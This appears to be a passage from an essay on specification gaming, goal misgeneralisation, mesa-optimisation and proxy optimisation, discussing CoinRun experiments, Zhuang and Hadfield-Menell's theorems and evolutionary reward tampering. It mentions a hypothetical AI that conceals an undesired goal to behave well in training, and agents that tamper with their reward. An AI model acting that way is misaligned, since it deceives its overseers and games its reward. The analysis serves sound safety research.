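Suppose a search returns a recogniser that accepts every valid left pattern and ignores the right half of the image. Someone could conclude that the cost function is a poor proxy for what the designer wants, that the recogniser behaves as if its task were only to detect an object on the left, or that the recogniser actually has this narrower task as its goal. These claims are easy to confuse, and they need different evidence.

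Shuffling the right half is enough to establish the narrow behaviour. Scoring a hand-written full solution helps to show whether the cost function, the tests or the search caused it.

None of this is evidence about whether the recogniser has a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. A neural network could be an optimiser, for instance if it predicted the results of several plans and chose the best. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser. Its *learned objective* could differ from the loss that its developers trained it on.

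By this definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A table with 256 entries could give exactly the same answers as the one-sided recogniser. The mushroom networks that relied on alternation had almost no connections, too few to compare plans. They don't show whether a larger system trained on a poor proxy would come to pursue that proxy.

Ofria's digital organisms stopped copying themselves when they met the inputs of the test environment. To do this, an organism needed only an instruction amounting to "if these inputs appear, don't copy", which selection would favour even if nothing in the organism represented the test or its purpose. This case is the easiest to over-interpret, because from the outside the organisms behaved similarly to a hypothetical AI system described in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah,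 Krakovna and colleagues, 2022). That system has an undesired goal, knows its designers would penalise it for showing this, and therefore behaves well in training.

### When the reward is correct

An experiment on learned goals should use a correct reward, since a faulty one could by itself explain the unwanted behaviour. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a correct reward in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

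This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what the reward measures. Running right and fetching the coin earned the same reward on every training level, a gap similar to the one in the mushroom tests. The remedy is also similar. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

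The score alone can make this failure look like partial success. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels after the coin was moved, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin often lies on the way. The trained agent didn't seek the coin out, and its small advantage may come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

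In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

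It isn't always obvious which generalisation is wrong. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem in 89 per cent of the trials they counted. Nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered, so this is a failure only if the designer meant shape.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little extra training or a different prompt would be enough to make it do the task well. In one experiment, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent still navigated well, but it kept following the bot and repeatedly collected penalties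 that it could observe. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as a loss of capability.

The alternating mushroom networks would not meet this condition. They had too few connections to learn from the item codes, so they aren't an example of a skill being used for the wrong goal.

Even a clear case of goal misgeneralisation doesn't establish a learned objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Shah, Varma and colleagues say their definition of goal misgeneralisation requires no internal representation of a goal and no "desire" to pursue it. In one of their examples, they gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before working out a sum. When they then asked it for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?". This behaviour fits the goal "ask at least one question before answering", but a habit copied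 from the examples explains it just as well.

Langosco and colleagues likewise say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, but they offer a formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed. The test compares the probability of a path under an agent pursuing some reward with its probability under a mixture of fixed policies. In a small grid world, a path to the place where the goal used to be had a probability above 0.999 of coming from a goal-directed agent. A path that broke down when the starting point moved had a probability of 0.07. The test uses only the path, so it can show that a goal describes the behaviour well, but not how the system chose its moves.

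The experimenters also looked at the two parts of the CoinRun agent, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and the highest when the agent was touching the end wall. If the actor had been seeking the states the critic valued most, it would have stayed at the wall. But when the experimenters made the wall permeable, the actor went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. The reward was for the coin, the critic valued the wall and the actor moved right, so it would be wasted effort to look for a single goal in an agent like this.

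Researchers would have stronger evidence of a learned objective if they blocked an agent's usual route and it found an unfamiliar one to the same place, because a simple rule such as "move right" would then be a poor explanation. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that trains in mazes where every door is red, so that "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. Its choice between blue doors and other, red objects in a new maze would show which feature it follows. The most direct evidence would come from inside the network. If researchers could also find the part that represents the target, change it from red to blue, and see the agent plan efficient routes to blue objects, they would have good reason to say that it pursues a learned objective. Ablating an input to a small evolved circuit can't provide this kind of evidence.

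A separate argument comes from biological evolution, which selected our ancestors for reproduction but produced people who care about food and love, and who sometimes decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues treat this as a case where an optimiser produced other optimisers with different objectives. It is some evidence that this can happen, and people, unlike the evolved circuits, really do plan. But it is a single case, and natural selection acts on genes over generations, while gradient descent adjusts a network's connections directly. Hubinger and colleagues call the analogy evocative and don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. They also note that most organisms, such as plants, only carry out heuristics that evolution selected, and the evolved circuits are much more like plants than people in this respect.

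### Leaving an attribute out of the objective

A poor proxy can do harm even if nothing acquires a goal of its own. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about several attributes of the world, which all draw on the same limited resources, and a machine whose objective includes only some of those attributes. The paper proves that if the machine maximises the proxy and settles in a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum in that state.

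To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute is still above its minimum. The machine can lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This raises the proxy, so the proxy wasn't yet at its maximum.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two attributes, *x* and *y*, which could be the speed and reliability of a product. The designer wants *x* + *y* to be as large as possible, but the proxy is *x* alone. Neither attribute can fall below 0, and the resource limit is

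2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> ≤ 20

so each extra unit of an attribute doubles what that attribute costs. Suppose the product starts with 3 of each, and the machine leaves reliability alone until it needs the resources.

| Speed (the proxy) | Reliability | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.2 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the machine uses spare resources, and the product improves. After that, it can increase speed only by taking resources from reliability, and each further unit of speed reduces reliability by more. The last step raises speed by 0.05 and lowers reliability by 0.70.

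The proxy here is a weighted sum that gives reliability a weight of zero. Even a badly chosen weight would be much better. With a weight of 0.5, half the correct value, the best product has a speed of 3.74, a reliability of 2.74, and a true utility of 6.47, close to the maximum of 6.64.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Reducing any attribute frees resources that the machine can spend on the others.
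- More of a mentioned attribute always raises the proxy, which has no cap.
- The proxy stays the same throughout.
- The machine actually reaches the maximum of the proxy.
- Nothing outside the proxy, such as a rule or a person, stops the machine from lowering an omitted attribute.

Evolutionary search often breaks these assumptions. It can stall on a plateau and never reach the maximum. Scarce resources also aren't needed to explain the alternating mushroom networks, because the alternating rule scored slightly better than learning. The model fits best when the designer also selects for small candidates, so that using a connection for one input leaves one fewer for another.

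Pushing an omitted attribute to its minimum doesn't always lower true utility. If the product in the example starts with 2 of each attribute, its true utility is 4, and maximising speed alone raises it to 4.25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore prove a second theorem about when harm is certain. It requires compactness, which roughly means that continuing to change the world in one direction eventually exhausts resources or makes things worse than any chosen level. Under this condition, maximising the proxy pushes true utility below any chosen level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If reliability in the example could fall to −10, maximising speed would produce a speed of 4.32 and a true utility of −5.68.

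Neth has two objections to this theorem. First, the minimum may not be low enough for the harm to occur, as with the product that starts at 2 and 2. Second, compactness fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, but maximising a proxy can clearly do damage in such a world too.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell partly answer the first objection themselves, since they openly state the requirement of a low minimum and say that driving omitted attributes to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal". As for the second, their theorem is about unlimited losses, which can't happen if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Compactness is a reasonable condition for that claim, but it is too strict for the more ordinary claim that the designer ends up worse off than before, which is the one that matters to most designers.

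For the ordinary claim, Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute start above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum be worse than the starting state. The product that starts at 3 and 3 meets this condition, because it scores 6 and the best product with no reliability scores 4.25. The product that starts at 2 and 2 doesn't. The condition comes close to assuming its conclusion, but it is useful because it prompts the designer to ask whether any amount of speed would make up for having no reliability. If no amount would, maximising speed alone will eventually make the product worse than it was.

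Both papers discuss remedies. One is to require the machine to keep omitted attributes constant, in which case it stops in the example at a speed of 3.58 and a true utility of 6.58. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a designer can do well by regularly changing which attributes the proxy mentions. Neth points out that these remedies require someone to measure or control the omitted attributes, which may be missing from the proxy because nobody could measure them. He suggests stopping when true utility begins to fall. This requires less knowledge, but the damage may appear late or have another cause. For an evolved program, held-out tests can give some warning that true utility is falling.

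### Proxies that fail only in rare cases

In the speed example, the proxy becomes a steadily worse guide the further the machine optimizes it. Some evolved exploits are more abrupt. Commenting on the anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected, Terence Tao pointed out that the location of a function's maximum can be very unstable. An approximation that agrees with the function in typical cases may therefore have its maximum somewhere completely different because of a few edge cases.

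For example, suppose a simulator scores a million aircraft-brake controllers correctly except for ten, whose enormous forces overflow and register as no stress. Someone who checks 1,000 controllers at random has a 99 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong, but a search that finds the highest score returns one of the ten. The simulator's 99.999 per cent accuracy is therefore almost irrelevant to whether the selected controller works.

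This is one way to understand Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms by which optimising a measure too hard can go wrong. A fair objection to using the anecdotes to illustrate these mechanisms is that many of the proxies were bad even in typical cases. Krcah's first score for jumping rewarded any tall creature for standing still, and most of the libtiff test scripts were a poor measure of almost any patch. Such cases are weak evidence that strong optimisation ruins good cost functions, though they do show that people write bad ones.

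The test that GenProg's empty list passed is a better example of Tao's point. Checking whether the output is in order is a sensible way to compare programs that return the numbers they received, but it doesn't work for a program that returns none of them.

The two kinds of fault need different checks. A designer can catch a proxy that is bad in typical cases by scoring a few ordinary candidates before the search and checking whether the ranking makes sense. This would probably have exposed the flaw in Krcah's score, since a motionless tower is easy to try. It would almost never expose the overflowing brakes, so the designer also has to examine the winning candidates.

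### How much weight the anecdotes can bear

Lehman and colleagues gathered their anecdotes through a call to mailing lists on digital evolution and presented 32 of them as a "greatest hits" collection. The accounts are first-hand and their contributors are co-authors, so the collection is good evidence that the reported events happened. It can't be used to estimate how often such events occur, because nobody counted the experiments in which nothing surprising happened.

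It isn't clear in which direction the collection misleads. A call for surprising stories attracts dramatic failures and leaves out the runs that worked as expected. But a candidate that ignores an input produces no story if nobody notices. Lehman and colleagues also say that researchers often treat such results as a nuisance, fix the bug and never publish them. Misspecified cost functions are only one of their four categories of anecdote, and another consists of solutions better than the experimenters had thought possible.

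A controlled experiment avoids the selection of stories because the experimenters choose the tasks before they know what will happen. *Reward tampering and evolutionary computation* (Nilsen, Nygaard and Ellefsen, 2023) reports such an experiment on *reward tampering*, in which an agent breaks the link between its reward and the intended task. Nilsen's 2021 thesis of the same title gives the example of a robot that gets into the computer running its code and rewrites the reward function. An agent can also tamper with the information that goes into the function.

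The researchers compared four evolutionary algorithms in two simulated environments where tampering was possible. One algorithm selected for reward in the usual way, one searched for new kinds of behaviour, and two selected for both quality and variety. Whether an algorithm found and kept safe solutions depended heavily on whether it preserved diversity, and the algorithms that searched for diverse *behaviour* did best. Safe solutions were better and more reliable when the algorithm was told which differences in behaviour mattered for the task, but algorithms using a general-purpose measure of diversity still found some. Nilsen's thesis adds that the possibility of tampering could also hold back learning of the intended behaviour.

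This is better evidence about which search methods help than an anecdote would be, but the two environments were built to allow tampering, so they can't show how common it is elsewhere. A diverse population gives the designer candidates to choose from, but if tampering earns more reward than doing the task, the safe candidate won't have the highest score and someone has to identify it by other means. A candidate that tampers also need not have reward as its goal, since selection keeps any behaviour that raises the recorded score.
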